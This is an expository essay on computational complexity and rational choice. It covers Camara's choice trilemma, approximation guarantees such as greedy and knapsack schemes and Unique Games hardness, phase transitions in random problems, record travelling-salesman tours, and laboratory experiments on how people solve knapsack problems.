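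Echenique (2014) proves in *Testing for separability is hard* that deciding whether a set of purchases is consistent with separable preferences is NP-complete. An earlier proof needed the number of goods to grow with the number of purchases, but his works with only nine goods. He starts from a 3-SAT problem and turns each variable into two bundles of goods that the purchases leave unranked. Separability requires the shopper to rank these two bundles the same way whatever else is in her basket, so the ranking can stand for "true" or "false". For each clause, he then adds purchases that would make her preferences cyclic unless at least one of the clause's three rankings makes the clause true. The purchases are therefore consistent with separable preferences exactly when some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

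An economist also can't conclude from a shopper's purchases alone that the shopper has been solving a hard problem. Camara cites a 2011 result by Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman, who showed that if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases by a shopper with a budget, then so does one that the shopper could maximize in polynomial time.

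## Accepting an option that is nearly the best

When a problem has no structure that makes the best option easy to find, a decision-maker may still have a fast method that always gets reasonably close. Computer scientists usually measure closeness by the *approximation ratio*, the share of the best attainable score that a method guarantees on every menu. The trader who packs pepper and cloves, worth £46, gets 98% of the £47 she could have carried, but her method has a ratio of 0.98 only if it does at least that well for every set of sacks and every weight limit. When the aim is to minimize a cost, the ratio is at least 1, and a method with a ratio of 2 never chooses an option that costs more than twice the minimum.

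### Getting as close as one likes

Packing the sacks in order of value per kilo, the obvious rule for the trader, does not guarantee her any minimum share of the best possible value. Suppose she has a 1 kg sack worth £5 and a 10 kg sack worth £40. She packs the small one first, the large one no longer fits, and she leaves with an eighth of the value she could have carried. A more extreme pair of sacks would make this share as small as we like.

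She can repair the rule by comparing the load it gives her with the most valuable sack and taking whichever is worth more. If every sack fits in the pack by itself, this gets her at least half the best value. If she could open the sacks, she would do best to pack them in order until one didn't fit, then fill the remaining space with part of that one. So the sacks already packed and the one that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best load, and either the packed sacks or the one that didn't fit must be worth at least half of it.

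With more computation she can get as close to the best load as she likes. Suppose she has sixty sacks, the most valuable is worth £30,000, and she wants at least 99% of the best value. She rounds each sack's value down to a multiple of £5, then goes through the sacks one at a time and records the lightest load that reaches each possible total. The total is at most £1.8 million, so there are about 360,000 possible totals at most. Recording each of them for each of the sixty sacks takes about 22 million entries, which a computer can fill in well under a minute. Rounding lowers the value of each sack by less than £5, and so lowers the value of any load by less than £300. The best load is worth at least £30,000, because she could carry the most valuable sack alone, so she loses less than 1%.

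To guarantee 99.9% of the best value, she would round to 50p and fill in ten times as many entries. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published the first scheme of this kind in 1975. Its running time is polynomial in the number of sacks and in one divided by the permitted loss, so the knapsack problem is about as easy to approximate as an NP-hard problem can be.

### Greedy choice

Many problems have no such scheme, but the decision-maker can still secure a fixed share of the best option's utility. For product menus, Camara studies a *greedy* method, in which she makes her decisions one at a time. Each time, she picks the option that scores highest given what she has already chosen, as if all the remaining decisions would yield nothing.

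Choosing greedily can go wrong for the café that needs one delivery of bread each morning. Suppose the roads are in one of two conditions, the first slightly more likely. One baker offers a contract to deliver in condition 1 or a contract to deliver in condition 2, and the café can choose only one. A second baker can deliver only in condition 1. The greedy café considers the first baker alone and picks condition 1, so it has bread on just over half of all mornings. If it had picked condition 2, the second baker would have covered condition 1, and the café would have had bread every morning.

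Camara proves that the greedy method always gets at least half the best score if getting more never lowers utility and returns diminish. Diminishing returns here means that a gain in one decision adds no more utility when the other decisions have already produced gains than it would if they had not. His printed definition is so strict that only linear functions satisfy it, but his proof needs only this weaker condition. He adapts David Johnson's 1974 argument about satisfying logical clauses.

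The greedy method works because each choice lowers the best score still reachable by at most the amount that choice added. The option needed to get the best score reachable before the choice would have added no more at that moment, or the greedy method would have picked it. With diminishing returns, that option would also add no more on top of the later choices. The total drop from the best possible score to the greedy score is therefore at most the sum of the greedy gains, which is the greedy score. So the greedy score is at least half the best possible score.

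Greedy choice does better when the only restriction is on the number of items. Suppose a clinic can hire any ten interpreters and wants to cover as many languages as possible. At any stage, adding all ten members of the best team would close the gap between the number of languages covered so far and the number the best team covers, so at least one of them would close at least a tenth of it. A greedy hire adds the most new languages, so it closes at least that much. After ten hires, the gap is at most 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the best team's total, which guarantees the clinic about 65% of that total. As the team size grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share for teams of every size unless P = NP.

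The café can also reach 1 − 1/e with a randomized method that Camara describes in an appendix. It first solves an easier problem in which it may sign fractions of contracts, say 30% of one and 70% of another. It then chooses at random which contracts to sign, using the fractions as probabilities. Suppose ten bakers each supply a tenth of a delivery in some road condition. The easier problem counts this as one full delivery. After the draw, the café goes without bread only if all ten draws fail, which has the same 35% chance as before.

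### Problems with no useful guarantee

For other problems, a fast method with even a very poor guarantee would solve an NP-hard problem. Suppose a fast method always finds a travelling salesman a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest, whatever the distances between towns. We could use it to find out whether a road network has a tour that visits every town once, which is an NP-hard question. We give every real road a length of 1 km and every missing road a length of 1,000 km times the number of towns. If a tour of real roads exists, the method must return one, because a tour with even one missing road would be more than 1,000 times as long. The same proof works with a million in place of 1,000. However, it relies on some direct routes being much longer than detours. If going through a third town is never shorter than going direct, a fast method that Nicos Christofides found in 1976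 guarantees a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

Approximating the largest group of mutual friends is almost as hard. Among n people, picking any one guarantees a group at least 1/n the size of the largest. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that guaranteeing even 1/n^0.99 is NP-hard. A more recent result concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for whole-number multiples of given vectors whose sum is as close as possible to a target point. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, one of the ten results is that approximating this problem is hard even within a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size.

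The travelling salesman proof works because it creates a gap, with the right answer scoring far better than any wrong one. Such a gap is harder to create when the score is the share of clauses that hold, because failing one clause in a million hardly changes the score. The usual tool is the *PCP theorem* from the early 1990s, which *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) describes as the starting point for many reductions about approximation. According to the theorem, anyone with a proof that the answer to an NP question is "yes" can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. A correct proof always passes, and any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least half the time.

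We can turn every possible spot check into a condition on the symbols. If the claim is true, some choice of symbols meets all the conditions, and if it is false, no choice meets more than half. If a method always found a choice that met more than half as many conditions as the best choice, we could use it to tell true claims from false ones.

Håstad later found the exact limit for 3-SAT. If every clause has three different variables, setting the variables by coin tosses satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can hold together. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can therefore guarantee a better ratio than coin tosses achieve on average. The limit applies to the café too, because each three-part clause becomes a road condition in which three contracts bring bread.

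### What the Unique Games proof settled

For other problems, a wide gap remained between what the best method guaranteed and what had been proved hard. One is the *maximum cut* problem, which a host faces if she wants to divide her guests between two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. Choosing each guest's room by coin toss separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the guarantee to about 0.878 of the largest possible number, using *semidefinite programming*, an extension of linear programming.

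Their method gives each guest an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and a computer turns the arrows so that those of quarrelling guests point as far apart as possible. A quarrelling pair whose arrows are at angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for parallel ones. A random flat cut through the centre then assigns the guests to rooms, and it separates the pair with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the pair's score is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878.

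*Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) traces the attempts to show that this odd number was a real limit rather than a flaw in the method. A 1998 proof showed that guaranteeing more than 83/84 is NP-hard, and a later proof lowered the threshold to 16/17, about 0.941. Nobody could lower the threshold further without assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

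Suppose a festival organizer must give each band one of 1,000 starting times. For some pairs of bands, a rule determines each band's time from the other's, such as "the second band starts three slots after the first". The formal definition in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) allows any rule that matches the times one to one, which makes the game "unique". If all the rules can hold at once, she can easily find the times by trying each of the 1,000 times for one band and following the rules from there. If only 99% can hold, this method fails because following one bad rule can give the wrong time for every band after it. Khot conjectured that, with enough starting times, it is NP-hard to distinguish a festival where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers any other pair of percentages, as long as the higher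 is below 100 and the lower is above 0.

The host's problem is a small unique game, with two rooms instead of 1,000 times. Every rule requires two guests to be in different rooms.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarizes the proof as a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into unique games. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture matters because it makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. For the main applications, OpenAI also released direct proofs that don't use the conjecture. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who lists maximum cut and all constraint satisfaction problems among these applications. Constraint satisfaction problems include MAX 2-SAT, which Camara's reductions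 use.

The table gives the ratios for three problems. The "limit" column gives the ratio that no polynomial-time method can improve on by any fixed amount unless P = NP.

| Problem | Best guarantee | Limit before October 2026 | Limit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| MAX 2-SAT | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | 1.414 | 2 |

Michael Lewin, Dror Livnat and Uri Zwick developed the method for MAX 2-SAT. In 2024, Joshua Brakensiek, Neng Huang and Zwick showed that the method's ratio is the best possible if Khot's conjecture is true.

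Vertex cover is the problem of guarding all of a city's streets with as few guards as possible, where a guard at a junction covers every street that meets there. The city can take any unguarded street, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every street is guarded. The streets it picks share no junctions, so any solution needs at least one guard for each of them, and this method never uses more than twice the minimum. If P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee even 1.99 times the minimum.

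Given the proof, researchers who look for a better guarantee on these problems, over all inputs, are in effect trying to prove P = NP. The proof doesn't change how well existing methods work.

### Camara's trilemma

A decision-maker who settles for a good share of the best score may have to violate the expected utility axioms. To show this, Camara distinguishes the decision-maker's *objective* from her *revealed utility function*. Her objective is the function whose average she cares about, such as profit or pleasure. Her revealed utility function is any function whose expected value her choices maximize, and she has one only if her choices satisfy the axioms. If her objective is intractable, she could still satisfy the axioms by maximizing the expected value of an easier function, and hope that her choices also do well by her objective.

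By Theorem 4, this hope fails for many objectives. Suppose an investor's objective is the square root of her total income, and she faces 100 decisions. In each, she must take one of two contracts, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. The private contract pays in a state of the world that belongs to that decision alone and has probability 1/102. The shared contract pays in a single state that is common to all the decisions and has probability 2/102. Only one state can occur.

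If she brackets, she looks at each decision alone and takes the shared contract all 100 times, because it is twice as likely to pay. With probability 2/102 she receives 100, which is worth 10 to her, and otherwise she gets nothing. Her average utility is 20/102, or about 0.20. Taking every private contract would give her 1 in each of 100 states, for an average utility of 100/102, or about 0.98.

The greedy method does slightly better still. In the first decision the investor takes the shared contract, just as the bracketer does. In the second she accounts for the shared contract she already holds. Another one would raise her utility in the shared state from 1 to only 1.41, which would add 0.83/102 to her average, while a private contract would add 1/102. She takes the private contract here and in every later decision, and ends with the best attainable average, 101/102, or about 0.99.

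With d decisions, the bracketer gets 2√d/(d + 1) of the best score, which is 87% for three decisions, 20% for a hundred and 2% for ten thousand. So consistency doesn't lower the score much when there are few decisions.

A consistent investor whose choices are tractable can't avoid this by using a cleverer utility function than the bracketer's. The separability theorems imply that interactions can't be spread densely across her decisions, so she must have a large group of decisions of which no two interact. (If we give interacting decisions different colours, we need few colours because interactions are sparse, so the most common colour covers many decisions.) A menu can offer the private and shared contracts only in that group. She then makes each of those decisions separately and runs into the same problem as the bracketer. Her objective treats all decisions alike, so it doesn't matter which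 ones the menu uses.

As the number of decisions grows, no chooser who is both tractable and consistent can guarantee any fixed share of the best score, while the greedy method guarantees half. Camara calls this a *choice trilemma* because a chooser cannot be tractable, be approximately optimal and satisfy the axioms all at once. Exact maximization is not tractable, bracketing is not approximately optimal, and greedy choice violates the axioms. The theorem covers objectives that treat the decisions alike, always rise with income, have diminishing returns, and flatten out enough that n payments are worth at most n raised to some power below 1. It does not cover a risk-neutral investor, who can bracket and still get the best score.

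The printed proof of Theorem 4 uses a step from Theorem 2, whose assumption is now known to be false. The part of Theorem 2 that still holds can replace that step, and it requires only Theorem 4's own assumption that some NP problems have no polynomial-time method even with advice. The share then shrinks somewhat more slowly, but it still falls below any fixed level.

### Why greedy choice breaks the axioms

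The greedy investor gives her first decision absolute priority over the others. Suppose she has two decisions, each paying £1 on either heads or tails of the same coin, and her objective is still the square root of the total.

In one menu the coin is fair, and only a heads contract is available at the first decision, but she can choose heads or tails at the second. By then she already holds heads, so she strictly prefers tails, because £1 for certain scores 1 and an even chance of £2 or nothing scores 0.71. In another menu the coin is very slightly biased towards heads, and she can choose at the first decision, but only heads is available at the second. Without looking ahead, she first picks heads because it is more likely, and she ends up with both payments on heads.

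No utility function can explain both choices. The first choice means one payment on each side scores higher than two on heads by some fixed margin. A small enough bias in the coin changes the scores by less than that margin, so she should also have put one payment on each side in the second menu, but she doesn't, however small the bias.

She breaks the *continuity* axiom, which says that a small enough change in the probabilities can't reverse a strict preference. Camara compares her preferences to a lexicographic ranking, like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones tie. Dropping the continuity axiom would not remove the trilemma, because other good methods break other axioms. An investor could run the greedy method and bracketing on each menu and keep whichever option scores higher. She would never do worse than the bracketer and would keep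 her guarantee of one half, but she would effectively be using different utility functions on different menus. The café that draws lots may choose differently from the same menu on two occasions.

A common defence of the axioms is that people who break them sometimes choose badly by their own standards. But with a hundred decisions, the investor who obeys them gets a fifth of what she could have had, and an observer who checks only for consistency would call her the rational one. Camara concludes that people with limited computing power should try to do well by what they care about, even if an outsider couldn't make sense of their choices. His theorem supports this for someone who wants a guarantee over all product menus, but it doesn't show that consistent choosers do badly on the menus they usually face.

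### What a good ratio can hide

An option can have nearly the best score and look nothing like the best option. The trader's second-best pack has 98% of the value of the best, but one contains pepper and cloves and the other contains cinnamon and ginger. If she bought the second-best pack, an economist who predicted her purchases by assuming that she maximizes would be wrong about all four sacks. In 2012 Iris van Rooij and Todd Wareham raised this problem for psychologists who defend intractable models of the mind by saying that people approximate them. Finding an option that resembles the best one can be hard even when getting close to the best score is easy. For several standard problems, Feige, Michael Langberg and Kobbi Nissim showed that it is NP-hard to find a solution that agrees with a best one on noticeably more decisions than a random solution would.

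The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding a constant to a utility function never changes which option is best, but it does change the ratio. If the trader counted a £1,000 salary in her score, she could leave the pack empty and still have over 95% of the maximum. Camara therefore has to fix the zero by assuming that the outcome in which every decision yields nothing scores 0 and that no outcome has a negative score.

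Suppose the host has 1,000 quarrelling pairs of guests, and the best division separates 990 of them. A method guaranteed to separate at least 0.878 times the maximum might separate only 870, leaving 130 pairs together instead of 10. That is about 88% of the maximum, but the number left together is thirteen times the minimum. Counting separated pairs and counting pairs left together rank every division the same way. Yet the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that keeping the number of pairs left together within any fixed multiple of the minimum is NP-hard.

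This objection applies less to Camara's comparison between choosers than to the ratio itself. The investor who runs both methods and keeps the better result does at least as well as the bracketer on every menu, wherever the zero of the utility scale is set.

Lowering the standard doesn't always make a problem easier. In a game, a *pure Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which each player's action is the best reply to the others', and finding one is intractable in general. *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, that no player's action be the worst possible reply. Deciding whether a combination meeting this requirement exists is still NP-complete, and counting such combinations is as hard as any problem in #P. In potential games, one always exists, but finding it is as hard as any problem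 in PLS, a class of searches for an option that no single small change would improve.

One reason is that a player who has two actions with different payoffs can avoid the worst one only by taking the best one, so for that player the weaker demand is the same as the stronger one. The result also depends on there being many players. One player who knows what the others will do may find it easy to avoid her worst action, but her choice can turn another player's acceptable action into their worst. Ahunbay and colleagues find that the problem can become easier if some players are allowed to go without the guarantee, and that the stronger the guarantee is, the fewer players can have it.

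## Judging whether the cases that actually arise are hard

A proof that choosing is NP-hard concerns the hardest menus, which a decision-maker may never face. The next step is to find out how hard the menus that actually arise are, because difficulty varies enormously within one problem, even among menus of the same size.

### Where the hard cases lie

Suppose a computer writes 3-SAT problems at random. For each clause, it picks three of the n variables and tosses a coin to decide whether to negate each one. Any given setting of the variables makes a clause true with probability 7/8, so an average of 2^n × (7/8)^m settings make all m clauses true. With five variables there are 32 settings, and the average number that work is 8.4 for ten clauses, 1.3 for 24 clauses, and 0.3 for 35 clauses.

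In large random problems, the ratio of clauses to variables almost settles the answer. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, give 4.267 as the best estimate of the border. Below this ratio nearly every problem has a solution, and above it almost none does. (The formula alone would put the border at about 5.19, but a few problems with a huge number of solutions pull the average up.)

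Solvers take longest near the border. Far below it, so many settings work that a solver soon finds one. Far above it, the clauses conflict so much that a solver can often reject a partial setting after fixing a few variables. Near the border, few or no settings work, and conflicts appear only after the solver has fixed many variables. With sixty variables, the hardest problems tend to have around 260 clauses, and adding another hundred usually shortens the work. But problems above the border still aren't easy in the complexity theorist's sense. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the border, the proofs of impossibility that standard solvers build grow exponentially with the number of variables.

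Problems that do have solutions can become hard before the ratio reaches the border. Franco (2021) describes in *Computational complexity of decisions* how the solutions split into separate clusters as the ratio rises. A method that improves a setting by changing one variable at a time can then get stuck far from any solution.

Knapsack problems have a similar border. Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, studied the threshold question, whether some load that fits is worth at least a target amount. They expressed the pack's capacity as a share of the items' total weight, and the target as a share of their total value. They generated problems with up to fifty items, whose weights and values were independent random numbers up to ten million. As the target rose, the answer switched from almost always yes to almost always no within a narrow band.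 With fifty items, the hardest problems had a capacity of 40–52% and a target of 52–68%. Problems in the same region were hard for both of the solvers tested, which work in different ways.

The trader with six sacks of spices can carry 10 of her 24 kg, or 42% of the weight. In random problems with about that capacity, Franco found the border at around 62% of the total value. The trader's border is at only 44%, since her best load is worth £47 out of £106. Her spices all have roughly similar values per kilo, so she gains less by choosing well. The border's position therefore depends on where the problems come from, and an estimate based on random problems may not apply to real ones.

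Someone who only needs to reach a target can stay away from the border. The trader sees at once that £30 is within reach, because the pepper alone is worth that much, and a quick bound rules out £60. But to find the best load, she has to show that she can reach £47 and can't reach £48, which puts her at the border.

### What solvers can do

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet a team led from the University of Waterloo has found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that it is the shortest. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* calls this the largest road-map problem ever solved to proven optimality. The university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a slightly larger problem from chip design.

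Finding the tour took much less time than proving that it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had a tour less than 0.1% longer than the shortest within an hour of receiving the data. He had the shortest one by the next day, but the proof took about two more months.

The proof begins with a linear program in which the salesman may use fractions of a link between two stops, much as the trader could open her sacks. The software then adds rules that every real tour obeys and splits the problem into cases. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* gives an example from a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. In one solution of the linear program, the links in and out of one region added up to 2.8. A real tour crosses the edge of a region an even number of times, so the software separately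 considered tours with at most two crossings and tours with at least four. The bound rose in both cases, and this single split cut the gap between it and the best known tour from 4,147 seconds to 1,526.

The table shows how much work the Waterloo team's largest road-map problems took. The computing time is what a single processor core would have needed.

| Stops | Year solved | Cases examined | Computing time |
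|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean problem has twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same time. The team had changed its methods to examine fewer cases more carefully, and it says it may also have been lucky with this map. Smaller problems vary even more. In the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of Japan*, a tour of 1,628 Ministop shops took 78 seconds to solve, one of 13,571 7-Eleven shops took 58 hours, and one of only 1,204 roadside stations took 88 hours.

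When a problem is too large to solve exactly, solvers can still get very close to the best answer. The University of Waterloo also tracks the shortest known tour of the world's 1.9 million towns and other populated places. The best so far, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the 2021 record. Bounds show that it is within 0.05% of the shortest possible tour, but nobody has proved that it is the shortest.

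Knapsack solvers work so well that researchers have had to look for problems that challenge them. *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022) reports that a solver called COMBO handles most of the large problems in the literature within a couple of seconds. On a benchmark designed to be hard, COMBO failed to solve 315 problems in twenty minutes each. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (2026) introduces a solver called RECORD that left only 118 unsolved. The hardest of these problems have a capacity of ten billion units, so the trader's method of listing the best value for every size of pack would need ten billion entries per item.

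Since size predicts so little about difficulty, the most useful check is to run a good solver on menus the decision-maker actually faces. A haulage firm could run one on last year's delivery rounds and see how long it takes to prove that the best round it has found is optimal. If the solver nearly always does this within a minute, the firm can treat the problem as easy for rounds of that kind, but it can't assume the same for a new city with a different street plan.

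### Problems that are hard almost every time

For some problems, researchers expect a random case to be about as hard as the worst case. RSA encryption relies on this. The owner of a key multiplies two random prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and publishes the product. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but the system is secure only if finding the factors is infeasible for almost every key.

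Most theorists think that factoring is not NP-hard, so NP-hardness is a poor guide to how hard typical cases are. A problem can also be NP-hard when the cases that actually arise are easy. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption system on a knapsack problem, finding which items make up a given total weight. The general problem is NP-hard. But their keys began as lists in which each weight exceeded the sum of all the smaller ones, which makes the problem trivial, and they disguised these lists with some arithmetic. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise.

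Finding a hidden group of friends is another problem that theorists believe is hard on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people are friends, and someone then secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with each other. If the group has many more than √n members, fast methods usually find it. If it is much smaller, but still much larger than any group of mutual friends that arises by chance, theorists generally believe that no polynomial-time method usually finds it. Nobody has proved this kind of average hardness for any problem in NP, and it wouldn't follow from P ≠ NP.

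Nobody designs an ordinary shopper's menus to be as hard to choose from as an RSA key is to break. But a seller may profit from prices that customers can't easily compare, so we can't assume a menu is typical when someone with an interest in the choice wrote it. Franco and colleagues suggest that regulators could use measures of difficulty to decide when a financial product has become too complex.

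### Being right 99% of the time

Many people object to complexity arguments in economics because the worst cases may be rare. In reply, Camara's 2023 essay asks us to suppose that a method takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. Someone who can't wait a year could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick an option that isn't the best. She would always decide in about a minute and pick the best option 99% of the time.

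Suppose a person has a tractable way of choosing that finds the best option from the menus she usually faces, but not from every menu. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but she isn't maximizing expected utility, because the standard theory requires the best option from every menu. He concludes that people who dislike worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality, not of tractability.

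He is right about the definitions, but his reply limits what his theorems can predict. His result that tractable and symmetric choices must take the form of narrow bracketing applies only to someone who maximizes on every menu. The woman in his example doesn't, so she need not bracket. An economist who assumes maximization only to forecast purchases might accept being wrong 1% of the time. But the economist would need evidence that the error rate is that low on the menus people actually face, and that the errors aren't mostly on the menus where the most money is at stake.

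Camara's 99% figure is only an illustration. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) notes that everyday planning and causal reasoning often correspond to NP-hard problems, yet people arguably solve them quickly and often. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people find the best option and how far off they are when they don't.

### People packing knapsacks

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each. The items appeared on a screen as squares marked with their values and weights. Participants clicked items to add or remove them, and the computer displayed the total value and weight, so finding a load's value took no effort. For each attempt, they had four minutes and could earn up to $4, in proportion to the value of their load.

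Participants found the best load in 37.4% of attempts. The success rate was 74.4% on the easiest problem and 2.7% on the hardest. They tried about 14 different loads per attempt, while the average problem had 1,381 full loads, meaning loads with no room for another item. If they had picked full loads at random, they would have found the best one only about 10% of the time, so they must have had a better way of searching.

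On average, though, the loads participants submitted were worth 97.4% of the best load. A random full load would have been worth 85.3%, so participants made up about four-fifths of the difference between a random load and the best one. The remaining 2.6% was worth only about ten cents per attempt. Participants might have found the best load more often if it had been the only one that paid.

Murawski and Bossaerts used a measure called *Sahni-k* to explain why some problems were harder. It is named after an algorithm that Sartaj Sahni published in 1975, which starts with a few items and then packs greedily, adding whatever is worth most per unit of weight and still fits. Sahni-k is the smallest number of starting items from which greedy packing can reach the best load. In the trader's problem it is 1. If she starts with an empty pack, she takes the pepper and ends up with £46. If she starts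 with the cinnamon, the pepper no longer fits, so she adds the ginger and gets £47, the best load. With ten items, there are ten ways to start with one item and 210 ways to start with four.

Participants succeeded less often as Sahni-k rose. The same pattern had appeared in an earlier experiment with 124 people and the same eight problems. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) also reported it, in a trial that gave the problems to 40 people to test three stimulant drugs and a placebo. They solved 50.3% of the problems, and their odds of success fell by about 43% with each extra step in Sahni-k. The drugs made people spend longer and move more items around, but the loads they packed were worth slightly less.

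How people searched helps explain the pattern. They tended to start with the items worth most per unit of weight, as a greedy algorithm would. When they later removed an item, it was usually one they had just added, and they seldom reconsidered their first few choices, so their first full load strongly influenced their final one. When Sahni-k is high, getting from the greedy load to the best one can require replacing several items at once, and people who made larger changes did better on those problems.

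Sahni-k has two weaknesses as a measure of difficulty. Calculating it requires knowing the best load, so a decision-maker can't use it to tell in advance whether a problem will be hard. Also, eight problems are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them. For example, success was also lower when heavier items were worth more, which makes it harder to see which items are the best value.

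Participants' loads were also closer to the best value on the problems where fewer people found the best load (a correlation of 0.84). This is possible because a load can be worth nearly as much as the best one but share few items with it. Franco found the opposite with smaller knapsacks, where loads were worth less on the harder problems, so the correlation may be specific to these eight problems.

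### Finding the best load without knowing it

Of the participants who found the best load on their first attempt at a problem, 31.2% failed to find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that most of them hadn't realized they had found it. If they had known, they could have packed the same items again. The inference is plausible but not certain, because the computer presented the problems in random order and some people may have forgotten what they had packed.

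Participants could not easily tell whether they had found the best load, because the display showed the load's value but not whether a better one existed. This may also explain why they kept searching after they stopped finding better loads. They soon reached that point, so they spent most of their time without gaining anything, which Murawski and Bossaerts call a violation of basic economic principles. But someone who can't tell whether she has the best load has a reason to keep looking, even if she already has it.

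Each person visited on average 3.6% of the possible loads for a problem, but the twenty people together visited 42.1%, and on every problem at least one person found the best load quickly. Copying could therefore have helped a great deal, as Gilboa and colleagues argue about households, but that benefit depends on how people share what they find. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation, Computational Complexity, and Market Design*, ran three experiments in which people traded securities linked to knapsack problems. In complete markets, prices were noisy and knowledge of the solutions spread poorly.

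### Yes-or-no questions near the border

Franco and colleagues tested whether the border that makes problems hard for solvers also makes them hard for people. They gave one group satisfiability problems, shown as light bulbs with three switches each, and asked whether some setting of the switches would light every bulb. They asked another group whether a tour of some towns could be shorter than a given limit. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether any load that fitted in a knapsack would reach a target value.

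| | Satisfiability | Tours | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Size of each problem | 5 variables | 20 towns | 6 items |
| Problems per person | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Time limit | 110 seconds | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct answers | 87% | 85% | 83% |

Half of the problems were near the border and half were well away from it. Guessing would have given 50% correct answers. In the knapsack task, which Franco describes in more detail, people answered 75% of the problems correctly near the border, 92% when the target was much lower, and 91% when it was much higher. For satisfiability, the odds of a correct answer near the border were about a fifth of the odds elsewhere, and for tours they were about an eighth.

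People also spent longer on problems near the border. In the satisfiability task, however, they took longest on problems far above it, probably because those had 35 clauses to read, compared with 24 at the border. Yadav and colleagues also found that the time people spend on a knapsack problem peaks near the border.

Nearness to the border describes a whole class of random problems, and some problems in that class are easy. Franco and colleagues therefore also measured how far each target was from the best attainable score. For the trader, a target of £60 is £13 above her best load, or 12% of the total value of her sacks, while a target of £48 is £1 above it, or 1%. People made more mistakes when the target was closer to the best score. This distance accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between tour problems, 47% for knapsacks and 17% for satisfiability. It predicted accuracy poorly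 for satisfiability partly because every problem with a solution has a distance of zero, however many solutions it has.

When the right answer was no, people still found tour problems harder if the limit was just below what any tour could achieve. Franco and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants ruled out whole groups of tours by reasoning, as branch-and-bound software does. If participants had only tried one tour after another, every "no" problem should have been equally hard, since no tour would have worked. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that participants may have traced a good tour and answered no whenever it was far over the limit.

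In another experiment, Franco asked the 20 people from the knapsack task to find the best load from six items within a minute. They succeeded in 83.2% of trials, more than twice the rate of Murawski and Bossaerts' participants, who had more items to choose from. On problems whose best value lay near the border, they succeeded 77% of the time and took 46 seconds on average, compared with 97% and 36 seconds on the others.

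Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of this research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*. He concludes that the theory helps predict how well people will do and how much effort they will make, but doesn't settle which problems are hardest. People seem to discover that a problem is hard by working on it, rather than deciding in advance how much effort it deserves. Early brain signals don't correlate with measures of difficulty that are available beforehand. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, a brain-imaging study with yes-or-no knapsack questions, participants answered 78% correctly, close to the earlier result.

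Bossaerts also argues that participants in these experiments neither simply avoid this kind of uncertainty nor handle it as rational decision theory prescribes. Decision theorists usually class it as ambiguity, which they expect people to avoid.

### Small problems and high scores

The main experiments had between 20 and 40 participants each, nearly all aged between 18 and 35. The link between difficulty and success appeared in several of these experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages could easily differ in another group.

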